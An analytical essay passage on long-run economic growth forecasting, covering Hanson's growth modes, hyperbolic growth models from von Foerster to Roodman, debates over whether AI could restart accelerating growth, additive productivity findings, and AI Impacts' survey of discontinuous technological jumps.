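The doubling times don't show what would cause the next transition. Hanson looked for a cause by asking what could affect nearly the whole economy at once. Improving one part of a complicated system usually improves the whole only a little, and each further improvement to that part helps less. Manufacturing made up less than 10% of the American economy in 2008, so even a technology that made factories almost free would release less than a tenth of the economy's resources. He ruled out new energy sources and space colonies for much the same reason.

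Wages directly accounted for about two thirds of income in rich countries, and much of the rest paid for labour indirectly. Hanson thought machines had so far mostly made workers more valuable, because people still had to do whatever the machines could not. If machines could do almost every job, the number of workers would no longer depend on how fast people have and educate children.

He expected growth to rise for three reasons. Factories could make machine workers much faster than families and schools can raise and train human ones, and this alone might double or quadruple the growth rate. The cost of a worker would fall as fast as the cost of computing. A growing economy would also spend more on computers and use them more, so computers would improve faster. In 2008 he guessed that the best chance of getting such machines within a century was to scan a human brain in fine detail and run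 a copy on a computer.

He had been much more doubtful in March 1998, about two months before he first announced his forecast from growth modes. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) argued that a new technology can raise growth quickly only if it improves the worst investment that anyone still finds worth making. It would have to improve almost all kinds of capital at once, and he thought no single technology was likely to do so. He took trends in saving to suggest that all new technologies together might bring fast growth in about a century and a half.

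When Hal Finney forwarded the 2004 essay to a mailing list, he asked how Hanson could reconcile the two views. One possible answer in the later articles is that labour goes into almost everything, so cheap artificial workers might have a broad enough effect to meet the test of March 1998. Other bottlenecks would remain, such as land, regulation and physical processes that take time, all of which Hanson had listed in the earlier article.

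The causal argument also supports a smaller acceleration than the historical pattern does. In one of Hanson's formal models of machine intelligence, which a reader quoted on Overcoming Bias, the economy grows by 45% a year and doubles every 18 months. That is about ten times the usual growth rate, while doubling every two weeks would be several hundred times the usual rate. But Hanson wrote in 2004 that simple growth models could easily give a doubling time of a month or a week. Whether they do depends on how quickly machines could build more machines, and we can't learn that from the history of farming.

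### How has the forecast done?

Hanson tested both models by fitting them only to data up to 1900 and forecasting the next century. The four-term sum predicted a 35-fold increase in world product, close to the actual 37-fold increase. The CES model predicted only a 22-fold increase, mainly because it put the start of industry's dominance in about 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of industry's eventual doubling time was much closer, at 6.4 years instead of 6.3. Hanson concluded that the method's dates were less reliable than its growth rates.

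The four-term sum did respectably in this test, but Hanson preferred the CES model, which did worse and gives the more dramatic forecast. The test was also fairly easy, since industrial growth was well under way by 1900 and neither model had to predict a new mode.

A harder test is what a forecaster in 1700 would have predicted from the table's figures for brains, hunting and farming. The two earlier speed-ups, 152 and 246 times, would have suggested a new doubling time of four to six years. If farming lasted as many doublings as hunting, the change would come after 8.9 × 909, or about 8,100 years, in roughly AD 3230. The forecaster would have correctly expected a huge acceleration, but overstated it by a factor of about three or four and dated it more than a thousand years too late. Someone who extended the farming trend would have predicted growth far less accurately. This test makes the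 method look better than it is, though, because nobody in 1700 had these figures or a reason to pick these eras.

World product grew more slowly after 2000 than either model implies. Roodman notes that it doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is average growth of 3.7% a year. The four-term sum implies about 2.4-fold growth over that period. The CES model implies about 2.7-fold growth, with the doubling complete by 2013 or 2014.

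The gap has since widened. According to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026), the International Monetary Fund put world growth at 3.5% in 2025 and expected 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027. At 3.1% the economy takes nearly 23 years to double. The CES figures imply growth of nearly 6% in 2026 and rising. A war and high oil prices held growth down in 2026, but by then it had fallen short of the CES figures for a quarter of a century. The shortfall may still be consistent with Hanson's model, which never fitted every period closely. He saw fluctuations in the data lasting 500 to 1,500 years, and a few slow decades could be part of another one.

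Slower growth also pushes back any date that depends on counting doublings. If each doubling after 2019 takes about 21 years, industry will reach 16 doublings, the number animal brains went through, in about 2140 instead of 2072.

It has less effect on how fast the next mode might grow. If we replace the CES model's 6.3 years with a doubling time of 20 years, speed-ups of 144 and 246 times give new doubling times of about seven weeks and one month. We should also recalculate the industrial speed-up, which falls to 909/20, or about 45 times. A second speed-up of that size would give a doubling time of a little over five months.

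None of this refutes the prediction of a new mode. Three of the ten dates in the table had already passed when Hanson published them, and the next is 2032. Those three dates suggest that modes last for different numbers of doublings more than they suggest that a forecast failed. By Hanson's 2004 description, ordinary growth in 2026 would also be compatible with a transition that began a few years later. One reader of his blog complained that "within a century or so" was hardly a prediction, because most people who heard it would not live long enough to check it.

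### How much can three speed-ups show?

Even if every figure in the table were exact, there would be very few to extrapolate from. If the sizes of speed-ups, measured in halvings of the doubling time, follow a normal distribution, the standard formula for predicting one more value from the past three (7.2, 7.2 and 7.9) gives a 95% range of about 5.3 to 9.6 halvings. The new doubling time would then be between three days and eight weeks. This range is wider than Hanson's 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, but such a short doubling time would still be striking.

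Most of this confidence comes from including brain size in the series. Hanson admitted that the size of the largest animal's brain does not translate directly into world product, but he included it because a human economy could not begin until a land animal with hands had a big enough brain. Without it there are only two speed-ups, and the same formula gives a 95% range of doubling times from under an hour to about twelve years. Twelve years would be slower than the 6.3 years that the CES model already predicts for industry. Yudkowsky's objection, that events with such different causes may not belong in one series, matters most for the first speed-up, from brain growth to the human economy.

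In 2004 Hanson extended the series back to the expansion of the universe, in which the distance between galaxies doubles about every ten billion years. The largest brains grew about 300 times faster, which fits the pattern of speed-ups reasonably well. But the universe has barely completed one doubling, while the later modes lasted 7 to 16 doublings, so it doesn't fit the pattern Hanson used to estimate dates. By 2008 he was calling the modes for brains and the universe very speculative.

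With so few modes and so many things to measure about them, some regularities will turn up by chance. Hanson's *The Great Cycle Rule*, on Overcoming Bias, lists several more. Each transition took much less time than one doubling of the old mode, and the typical size of a human group in each mode was roughly the square of its size in the mode before, from 30 for foragers to 1,000 for farmers and a million for industry. A rule like this squaring one is easy to find in three numbers after the fact. A reader on the same blog asked Hanson to name his tests before looking at the data.

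Hanson thought doublings matter more than years because a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, or because people may make more attempts at one as the economy grows. Either way, transitions would depend on the scale of the economy, which would explain why later modes have been so much shorter in years. It does not explain why the economy should grow by a similar multiple before each transition, or determine how much faster the next mode will be. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* finds no very strong reason to expect the modes to follow any particular pattern, but still considers Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess.

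In his defence, Hanson argued that the earlier transitions are among the few concrete guides we have. He thought it would be foolish to expect every pattern to continue or to ignore the ones we can see. He answered the complaint that a doubling every two weeks is absurd by saying that a doubling every 15 years would have seemed just as absurd to farmers.

That is a fair answer to incredulity, but the pattern becomes hard to believe if we repeat it. Eight doublings at two weeks each take about four months, and another 150-fold speed-up would then cut the doubling time to a little over two hours. Hanson expected physical limits to stop growth within a few decades at most, even if the next mode doubled only every two years. So the series has to end at some point, and we can't tell from past doubling times whether it will end before or after the next transition.

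Roodman raises a more technical objection in a comment on Ben Garfinkel's *Does economic history point toward a singularity*. Hanson reported how closely his curves fitted, but did not say how random shocks enter the economy or whether the errors at neighbouring dates are related. Without such assumptions, nobody can calculate how likely the historical figures would be if growth came in separate modes, or compare that with their likelihood under another pattern of growth.

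## Has long-run growth come in jumps or as one smooth acceleration?

Hanson read the history of world product as a few long stretches of steady growth, each much faster than the last. Others see one continuous acceleration in the same figures. They think growth sped up because the population and the economy got bigger, and that farming and industry were unusually fast stretches of a process already under way. Both readings allow for much faster growth in the future, but they differ on how it would begin and how much warning people would get.

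### How growth can reach infinity on a date

The smooth reading usually starts from this equation:

dy/dt = *s* × *y*^(1 + *B*)

Here *y* is the size of the population or economy, *s* is a constant, and *B* measures how strongly the growth rate depends on size. Dividing both sides by *y* gives the growth rate, *s* × *y*^*B*. If *B* is 0, the growth rate is always *s*, which is ordinary exponential growth. If *B* is 1, an economy that is twice as large has twice the growth rate. Any *B* above 0 gives hyperbolic growth.

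To find where this leads, move the *y* terms to one side and integrate from a starting size *y*₀:

*y*^(−*B*) = *y*₀^(−*B*) − *s* × *B* × *t*

The right-hand side falls by the same amount every year, so it must reach zero. When it does, *y* is infinite. The wait is

1 / (*B* × starting growth rate).

With *B* = 1 and growth of 2% a year, that is 50 years. The first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5, the third 6.25 and so on, and infinitely many doublings fit into the 50 years. With exponential growth at 2%, every doubling would take 35 years.

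Growth can keep accelerating without output becoming infinite on any date. For example, Roodman describes a 1988 model by Lee in which the growth rate can itself grow exponentially.

### Friday 13 November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population. They reasoned that most animals compete for food, so their populations grow more slowly as they get larger. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might cope better with nature and grow faster. They gathered 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and chose the three numbers in their curve by least squares:

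population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

This corresponds to a *B* of about 1.01. In the equation, the population becomes infinite at 2026.87, which is Friday, 13 November 2026. They gave the date a margin of 5.5 years either way, so the exact day can't have been entirely serious. They wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". They also calculated that Charlemagne could have used the equation to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But none of these rulers would have had much reason to pick this equation over others.

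The curve predicted world population well for about three decades. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), it was closer in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections, and in 1987 Stuart Umpleby published an article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Accounts differ on when population fell behind the curve. IBTimes UK puts it at around 1993, *End of the world in 2026?* puts it at around 2000, and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, has population still ahead in 1994. The formula gives 5.64 billion for the start of 1994, which is so close to the actual figure that small differences between population estimates can move the date by a few years. For the start of 2026 it gives about 205 billion, while the actual population was about 8 billion.

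The growth rate fell below the curve more than a decade before the total did, so it could have given an earlier sign that the forecast was failing. On the curve, the yearly growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which is 1.5% in 1960, 1.9% in 1975 and 3% in 1994. Actual growth peaked at about 2% in the late 1960s and had dropped below the curve by the second half of the 1970s. The total stayed above the curve for longer only because it had built up a lead.

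Von Foerster and his colleagues had suggested that society could stop population growth by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. They imagined doing this through a control mechanism they called a "peoplo-stat". The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, without any such worldwide mechanism. The United Nations expects population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084, according to *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), a Hungarian news report from Origo.

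### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer (1993) gave hyperbolic growth a firmer economic basis. One person's use of an idea, such as a better plough, doesn't leave less of it for anyone else. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something useful, a population twice as large will improve its technology twice as fast.

The second half of the mechanism comes from Thomas Malthus. For most of history, better technology led to more surviving children instead of lasting increases in income, so population rose along with technology. The larger population then produced more ideas, which supported still more people. If technology's growth rate is proportional to population and population keeps pace with technology, population's growth rate is also proportional to population, which is the equation above with *B* = 1. Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million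 years. Roodman reports that Kremer estimated *B* at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11, using data up to 1960.

Roodman shows that growth can accelerate even if ideas get harder to find, provided that all other inputs to production keep growing with output. In his illustrative model, growth can explode unless each doubling of technology divides the productivity of a given amount of research spending by more than about 500. He adapted estimates for the United States since 1930 and got a factor of about 8. But the model assumes that a richer world keeps adding people and capital, and the assumption about people has looked doubtful since the 1960s.

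### Roodman's random histories

Roodman wanted to know how sure anyone could be about such a curve. Earlier researchers had mostly drawn a smooth line through the data and treated the gaps as errors. In real history, a plague or a lucky invention changes everything that comes after it. He therefore added a random shock at every instant, which feeds into later growth, and a constant rate at which the economy's productive capacity decays:

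growth rate = *s* × *y*^*B* + decay + shock

This makes actual history one of many that could have happened. In another, somebody invents the wheel a thousand years earlier. Roodman then looked for the values of *s*, *B*, the decay rate and the shock size that made the recorded figures for world product most likely.

His preferred estimate uses data from 10,000 BC to 2019, with one figure per decade after 1950. It gives *B* = 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of output therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, so each doubling takes about two thirds as long as the one before. In half of the simulated futures, output reaches infinity by 2047. The estimated chance that growth never explodes is about 1 in 10^69.

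That last number should not persuade anyone that an explosion is certain. It is the probability if the equation is right and the same parameters go on applying, and nearly all the real doubt is about those two assumptions. The median date is also less certain than its standard error of eight years suggests, because it depends on which data go into the model:

| Data | *B* | Median year of explosion |
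|---|---|---|
| World product since 10,000 BC, by decade after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 |
| World product since 1 million BC, by decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| World product since 1 million BC, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Population since 10,000 BC, by decade after 1950 | about 0.5 | 2175 |

Errors in the ancient figures matter less. When Roodman lowered all the figures in proportion to their uncertainty, the median year became 2050, and when he raised them it became 2043. But when he used De Long's series, which Hanson had also used, and ended the data in 2000, the median year was 2022.

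Most of the recorded figures since 10,000 BC fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of what the model predicts. This is a good fit for four parameters, though Roodman fitted them to the same figures. The model does badly when started a million years ago, giving humanity a 97.8% chance of never taking off. Roodman suggests that we may be the lucky survivors, or that the model leaves out too much, such as the invention of language.

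The model's remaining errors come in runs, but if the model were right, they would be unrelated to each other. World product was progressively further above the middle of the predictions in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and since 1960 it has moved steadily towards the bottom of the predicted range. In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman says that when he fitted the model only to data up to 1700, it gave about a 10% chance of output as high as that of 1820. That result alone is weak evidence against smooth acceleration, but a surge followed by a long shortfall is more what we would expect if growth jumped to a new rate and then stayed there.

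### Reading an impossible forecast

Output can't become infinite, so the equation must fail at some point. Roodman discusses what it leaves out. In the model, technical advances spread and fund further advances instantly, which is a reasonable approximation when the economy grows by 1% a year but perhaps not when it grows by 1% an hour. Correcting this would still leave room for enormous growth. Investment rates are also fixed in the model, although people would change how much they save and consume if the economy began to grow explosively. The model also leaves out the limited flow of usable energy from the sun and the earth's interior.

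To explore the effect of a physical limit, Roodman ran a simulation in which economic activity uses up natural resources that regrow slowly. Output began to explode as before, then the resources ran out and output fell to zero. He doesn't offer this as a forecast. He concludes that the infinity in his model may be a sign of instability, and that the world economy could speed up or collapse more easily than the last two centuries suggest.

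This is a sensible way to use the result. It gives forecasters a reason to assign more probability to both extremes, but it no longer gives them a date, which was most of what the equation seemed to offer.

### Two centuries of steady growth

Income per person in the United States has grown at about 1.7% a year since 1820, and the country has been near the technological frontier for most of that time. Roodman thinks this steadiness is harder to explain than the earlier acceleration. Standard growth models produce constant growth only because economists assume that some input, usually technology, grows at a constant rate. The most plausible outside source of constant growth is population, but American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. He therefore can't rule out that steady growth is a temporary departure from acceleration, lasting a century or two.

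However, the lack of an explanation for steady growth does not make it likely to end, and the recent record for the whole world is stronger evidence against the smooth curve. A reader commenting on *Hyperbolic growth* pointed out that the world economy has doubled three times since 1965, while its growth rate fell from about 6% to 3.5%. With *B* = 0.55, three doublings should have multiplied the growth rate by 3.1, from 6% to about 19%. The reader took the slowdown as weak evidence that the fastest growth has already happened.

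We can also ask how fast the economy should have been growing in 2019 to explode in 2047. Without shocks or decay, the answer is

1 / (0.55 × 28 years) = 6.5% a year,

roughly twice the actual rate. If we start instead from the 3.1% growth that the International Monetary Fund expected for 2026 and keep the same *B*, the explosion moves to about 2085. The date will keep receding if growth fails to rise.

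### Could AI close the loop again?

Kremer's mechanism may explain why the acceleration stopped. Once people stopped having more children as they got richer, higher output no longer led to more people who could come up with ideas. Women worldwide had about five children on average in the early 1950s and two and a half by the late 2010s.

Davidson argued in a 2021 report on AI and economic growth that this break explains both the long acceleration and the steady growth that followed. Once the number of workers stopped responding to output, machines and ideas alone could not keep speeding up growth. If AI could do people's work, including research, a larger economy could again pay for more workers, who would raise output further. Davidson judged explosive growth, which he defined as world product growing by more than 30% a year, plausible by 2100 but far from certain.

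The best reply is that the tasks machines can't do would hold back everything else. Suppose that half of all tasks need people, and that more of one kind of task is a poor substitute for the other. A simple formula for this is

output = 1 / (0.5/*m* + 0.5/*h*),

where *m* is how much work machines do and *h* how much people do. If both start at 1, output is 1. If *m* becomes infinite and *h* does not change, output only doubles. With machines doing 90% of tasks, the limit is ten times the original output, and with 99% it is a hundred times.

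Whether this prevents explosive growth depends on how many essential tasks AI still can't do. A tenfold increase over twenty years is about 12% growth a year, which is extraordinary but well short of 30%. If the human share of tasks kept shrinking towards zero, the limit would keep rising. Davidson's argument therefore requires AI to replace people in nearly everything that growth depends on, but it doesn't require the historical curve to be exactly hyperbolic.

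### How much can the pre-modern figures show?

The case for smooth acceleration is weakest before 1500, and much of Garfinkel's criticism concerns that period. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, he describes the population estimates for most of the world as guesswork even between 1500 and 1800. As late as the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%. Income figures are even scarcer. For dates between 10,000 BC and 1500, Roodman had income estimates for only a couple of years, and he filled the gaps by assuming that income per person rose along with population.

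Garfinkel fitted the hyperbolic equation to population data up to 1700 and found that *B* could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5. This range excludes Kremer's value of 1 but includes 0, so the data can't rule out exponential growth over that period. Roodman replied that the important question is whether *B* is above 0, not whether it equals 1, since any positive value leads to an explosion. Garfinkel agreed that his result meant little if the data were unreliable.

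Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thought that a simpler calculation got round some of these problems. Suppose that population grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700. If it had grown at the same rate for the previous 10,000 years, it would have increased by a factor of

5^(10,000/1,700) ≈ 13,000.

The actual increase was far smaller than that, so growth must have sped up between the start of farming and the industrial revolution. But Christiano recognized that this argument was fragile. If population only doubled between the year 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives a factor of about 100, which is close enough to the actual increase to make steady growth plausible. Much of the argument therefore depends on whether population estimates for the year 1 are too low by a factor of about two.

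Because the data were so poor, both men relied partly on what they knew about the causes. Garfinkel pointed out that farming societies differed from industrial ones in many ways, such as depending on plants and animals for energy, having slow transport, and doing almost no organized research. He also noted that growth in some modern countries has surged after bad institutions stopped holding it back, and thought something similar could have happened to the whole world. Christiano replied that having many causes makes a jump less likely unless something made them all change together, because separate changes would add up to a gradual acceleration. Garfinkel thought they had changed within a few centuries, and that some had helped cause others. For example, high wages in England may have encouraged people to invent labour-saving machines, and cheap coal made those machines worth running.

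Christiano accepted that there was a good reason to expect a jump in growth at the start of farming. If people both find and grow food, and only the amount they grow keeps increasing, total growth will rise quickly once farmed food becomes a large share.

By the end, Christiano and Garfinkel disagreed less about the future than about the past. Christiano summed up the historical evidence as "maybe, maybe not": acceleration has happened before, at intervals that seem related to how fast the economy was growing, so it may happen again. Garfinkel thought we might simply be very ignorant. Cold Takes calls the historical data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. None of this gives much support to a forecast of a particular year.

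### Productivity that adds instead of multiplying

Recent data are much better, and they cast doubt on the assumption that productivity normally grows by a constant percentage. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) studies total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. It compares exponential growth with additive growth, in which productivity rises by about the same *amount* each year.

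If American productivity in 1947 is set to 100, it has since risen by about 2.5 points a year. That was 2.5% growth at first, but only 1.25% by the time productivity reached 200. On the additive model, the slowdown in productivity growth that has long puzzled economists did not happen, because the yearly gain stayed the same.

Jones and colleagues tested both models on American data from 1890 to 2022 by forecasting ten years ahead from each date. They initially gave the additive model a 10% chance of being the better one, and by the end this had risen to nearly 100%. Its average squared error was less than half that of the exponential model. It also did better in most of the 23 countries they examined. Productivity in South Korea and Taiwan rose in nearly a straight line even while the two economies were catching up rapidly. The result for China was unclear.

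Additive growth means a *B* of −1 in the hyperbolic equation, so each doubling of productivity halves its growth rate. Roodman's estimate of *B* is much higher, at 0.55, but it measures something different. World product also depends on population and capital, and Roodman's figures cover 12,000 years, nearly all of them before families became smaller. Jones and colleagues did not test a hyperbolic model, and they acknowledge that they could not reject curves that bend upwards less than an exponential one. Still, if productivity has grown by the same amount each year for ninety years, the feedback from ideas to more ideas has been much weaker than hyperbolic growth requires.

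The straight line also had a break in it. Before about 1930, American productivity rose by much less each year. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, an earlier version of the work, extended the series back to 1550 with British data and found further breaks at about 1650 and 1830. With the 1930 level set to 100, his figures imply the following growth rates:

| Period | Points added each year | Growth rate at the start | Growth rate at the end |
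|---|---|---|---|
| 1650–1830 | 0.105 | 0.35% | 0.2% |
| 1830–1930 | 0.46 | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 1930–2020 | 4.18 | 4.2% | 0.9% |

In this picture, growth jumps at each break and then fades until the next, whereas growth within Hanson's modes doesn't fade this way. Philippon links the breaks to technologies with many uses, such as electricity and the internal combustion engine, which had their largest effect decades after their invention.

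The older breaks are much less certain than the modern straight line. Philippon dated them with the help of historical accounts instead of the formal tests he used for recent data. He had no direct measure of productivity for the years before 1890, so he estimated it from income per person and could not allow for changes in working hours. He also switched from British to American data in 1930, the year of the largest break. American data alone show a break at about that time, but the yearly gain rises by a factor of about three and a half, instead of the nine in the table.

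Even so, the yearly gain in his series rose about 40-fold between the first period and the last, and by construction all the increase came at two dates. A forecaster who extended the current line would have been right in most years and badly wrong after each break. Jones and colleagues found that neither of their models could predict the 1930s break.

### Telling jumps from smooth acceleration

For the distant past, the most useful evidence would be better population histories of separate regions. If the growth rate in each region was roughly steady, surged when people there took up intensive farming and then steadied again, that would support separate growth modes. A gradual rise in the growth rate between surges would instead favour smooth acceleration. Garfinkel had collected studies that date ancient settlements by radiocarbon, and they suggest distinct surges in several regions. Roodman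 found this the most interesting part of Garfinkel's work, but Garfinkel thought there was about a one in three chance that such data were too unreliable to distinguish the two patterns. Christiano suspected that researchers had dated the start of "intensive" farming by looking for when growth took off, which would make the match between the two dates meaningless. Dating intensive farming by independent evidence, such as irrigation works or changes in crop remains, would avoid this problem.

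A fair statistical comparison would also need a growth-modes model with random shocks. Hanson's model had none, and Roodman knew of no simple set of equations that produces growth in episodes. Without such a model, adding more modes will nearly always improve the fit, and it is hard to tell how much of the improvement is real.

Future growth will provide a cleaner test. If *B* is 0.55, growth should rise from about 3.1% to 4.5% over the next doubling of world product, which would take roughly nineteen years. If growth stays flat or falls through another doubling, it will be even harder to argue that growth is now accelerating smoothly. That result would be consistent with separate growth modes, but it would not show that another mode is coming.

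The two patterns would give people very different amounts of warning. On a smooth curve with *B* = 0.55, growth takes nearly 30 years to rise from today's rate to 6% a year, and about 27 more to reach 50%. In the transition Hanson imagined in 2004, the rise from 6% to 50% takes four years. A change on the scale of the 1930s would be slower and harder to recognize. The economist Robert Solow remarked on that break in 1957, using data that ended in 1949. When Jones and colleagues ran their test on the same data, the test barely distinguished the two models.

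Figures for the whole economy may not give the best warning, though. Christiano described how an automated part of the economy might double every year or two while it was still too small to affect the total. When it reached a tenth of the economy, it would add about 5 percentage points to growth, and a year or two later about 10. This would look like a sudden jump in world product, but measurements of the automated part would have shown rapid growth for years.

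## How often has a technology leapt far ahead of its trend?

Single technologies often have better historical records than whole economies, so it is easier to check how often their progress has jumped. Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found ten events that each put some measure clearly more than a century ahead of its earlier trend. Jumps of this size were rare in any given year, but they accounted for about 14% of the progress in an average trend. AI Impacts searched for trends with jumps, so technologies in general probably have fewer.

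Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, gives the number of trends as 37 at the start of her summary and 38 at the end. The main report uses 38.

### How AI Impacts measured a jump

The researchers collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped ahead of their trends. Many came from readers, friends and questions on Facebook and Quora, and the researchers found others by searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes. They also offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples, according to Discover. AI Impacts' *Incomplete case studies of discontinuous progress* (2020) still listed about fifty of the suggestions, including the Haber process for making ammonia.

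The researchers then had to choose what to measure. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a better cotton gin, which might change how much cotton a worker can clean in a day, how much it costs to clean a dollar's worth, or how many workers get hurt. The choice depended largely on which data they could find. They excluded measures that someone could invent just to show a jump, such as weekly seltzer deliveries to Grace's street after her household discovered the cheapest shop.

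At each data point, they estimated the trend from the earlier points. They assumed progress was linear or exponential unless it was very clearly something else, and took the average rate between two earlier points instead of fitting a line to all of them. If progress sped up, they usually started a new trend only after two surprisingly fast points in a row.

Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance, provide a simple example. They work only when very cold, and researchers try to find materials that work at higher temperatures. In 1986 the record was 35 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), and it had been rising by about 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987 a ceramic called YBCO reached 93 kelvin. At the old rate, that gain would have taken

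(93 − 35) / 0.41 = 141 years.

Only one year had passed, so AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* counts YBCO as a jump of 140 years.

AI Impacts calls a jump "large" if it was at least a hundred years ahead of the earlier trend, and "robust" if a researcher judged that trend clear enough for the jump to be a real departure from it. The pyramid at Meidum, for example, was more than a thousand years ahead of the calculated trend in structure height. Grace did not count it as robust, because the pyramid of Djoser had just broken the old trend and it was unclear what should come next. Of the 88 jumps of at least ten years, 39 were large, but only 14 of those were robust.

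### Ten jumps of more than a century

Ten events produced the 14 large, robust jumps:

| Event | Year | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | About 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
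| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of carrying passengers or weapons across the Atlantic | Over 100 for passengers, 351 for weapons |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive energy per weight | About 7,000 |
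| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| YBCO | 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Four of these events set speed records for crossing the Atlantic, and a faster method counts only once it can cross the whole ocean. The result also depends on the details of the measure. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

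Nuclear weapons made one of the largest jumps. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives had gone from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to nearly twice. Fat Man, the second bomb that the United States dropped on Japan, was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this increase would have taken about 7,000 years at the old pace, and other ways of drawing the trend still give more than 3,000. By 1960 the best explosive was 5 million times as powerful as TNT, a further increase of about a thousandfold in fifteen years (Grace 2015, *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*).

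The bomb did much less for explosive power per dollar. In 2014 prices, each additional early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT it could replace, while a ton of TNT had cost about $10,500 in 1920. The comparison is rough because the first figure covers the whole weapon and the second covers only the explosive. But AI Impacts found no clear sign that nuclear weapons were cheaper for their explosive power, let alone a century ahead of the trend.

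The *Great Eastern* is on the list because of ambition more than a scientific discovery. Isambard Kingdom Brunel, a British engineer, designed it to carry passengers to the Far East, and it had about six times the volume of any other ship afloat. Demand was never high enough to fill it, and it ran at a loss for years before its owners sold it. The new owners used it to lay the second telegraph cable.

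AI Impacts had no long record of ships in general, so it used the Royal Navy's largest warships as a substitute. This seems reasonable, because three years before the *Great Eastern*, the largest ship in the world was only about 4% bigger than the largest warship. If warships grew exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was 416 years ahead of the trend in tonnage, an old measure of cargo capacity, and 407 years ahead in weight.

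However, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) also found that a hyperbola matched the growth of warships well:

tonnage = 1 / (*c* × year + *d*)^(1/3)

Here *c* and *d* are constants. This is the same hyperbolic equation as for population and economic growth, with *B* = 3. If we plot 1/tonnage³ against the year, we get a nearly straight line that falls to zero in about 1869, when the formula gives an infinitely large ship. The curve passes every possible size before then, so a ship launched in 1858 can't be more than about 11 years ahead of it, however large it is. If the trend is hyperbolic, the *Great Eastern* was a jump of 11 years in tonnage or 13 in weight, rather than about 400 years.

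The lower figures don't make the ship much less surprising. A ship ten times as large would also have been about 11 years ahead, so years are a poor unit for measuring jumps when a curve is about to reach infinity. Real ships didn't follow the curve for long, either. Nuño Sempere, an independent forecaster, found in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* that nobody built a longer ship until 1899, so with hindsight the *Great Eastern* was about 41 years early.

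YBCO is the only other jump on the list that came soon after a surprise in basic science. Physicists had thought the leading theory of superconductors ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found the first of a new family of ceramics that could exceed this limit, and YBCO followed a year later. By 1988 the record was around 125 kelvin. AI Impacts treats this as the start of a new trend of 5.7 kelvin a year.

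A forecaster who relied on that new rate would have done badly. At 5.7 kelvin a year, the record would have risen from 133 kelvin to room temperature in about 28 years. Instead, excluding materials that work only under enormous pressure, it stayed at 133 kelvin for more than 30 years, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures*. Physicists at the University of Houston then raised it to 151 kelvin, as Quantum Zeitgeist's *University of Houston Physicists Achieve Highest Ambient-Pressure Superconducting Transition Temperature* reports.

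### How common were the jumps?

Three of AI Impacts' figures on large, robust jumps seem hard to reconcile: about 32% of trends had at least one, the average trend had one every thousand years (0.1% a year), and these jumps supplied about 14% of all progress.

An invented example shows how all three can be true. Suppose that ten trends each cover 300 years, and three of them contain one large jump. Then 30% of the trends have a jump. There are three jumps in a combined 3,000 years, which is 0.1% a year. If each jump supplies 45% of the progress in its own trend, the average across all ten trends is

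(3 × 45% + 7 × 0%) / 10 = 13.5%.

A high percentage of trends contain a jump because each record covers centuries. Jumps account for a large share of progress because a single one can equal hundreds of years of progress at the usual rate. In the real data, large, robust jumps supplied 38% of the progress in trends that had at least one.

The yearly rate is usually the most useful of these for a forecast. At 0.1% a year, a trend has a 2% chance of a large, robust jump in the next twenty years and a little under 10% in the next century. But this rate is an average over long periods of history, and nine of the ten events happened after 1850. The other event, the pyramid of Djoser, accounts for three of the 14 jumps because it appears in three overlapping records of height. The remaining 11 jumps would give a rate of 0.17% a year if all 38 trends had covered the whole period from 1850 to 2020.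 Many covered only part of it, so the actual rate for that period was higher.

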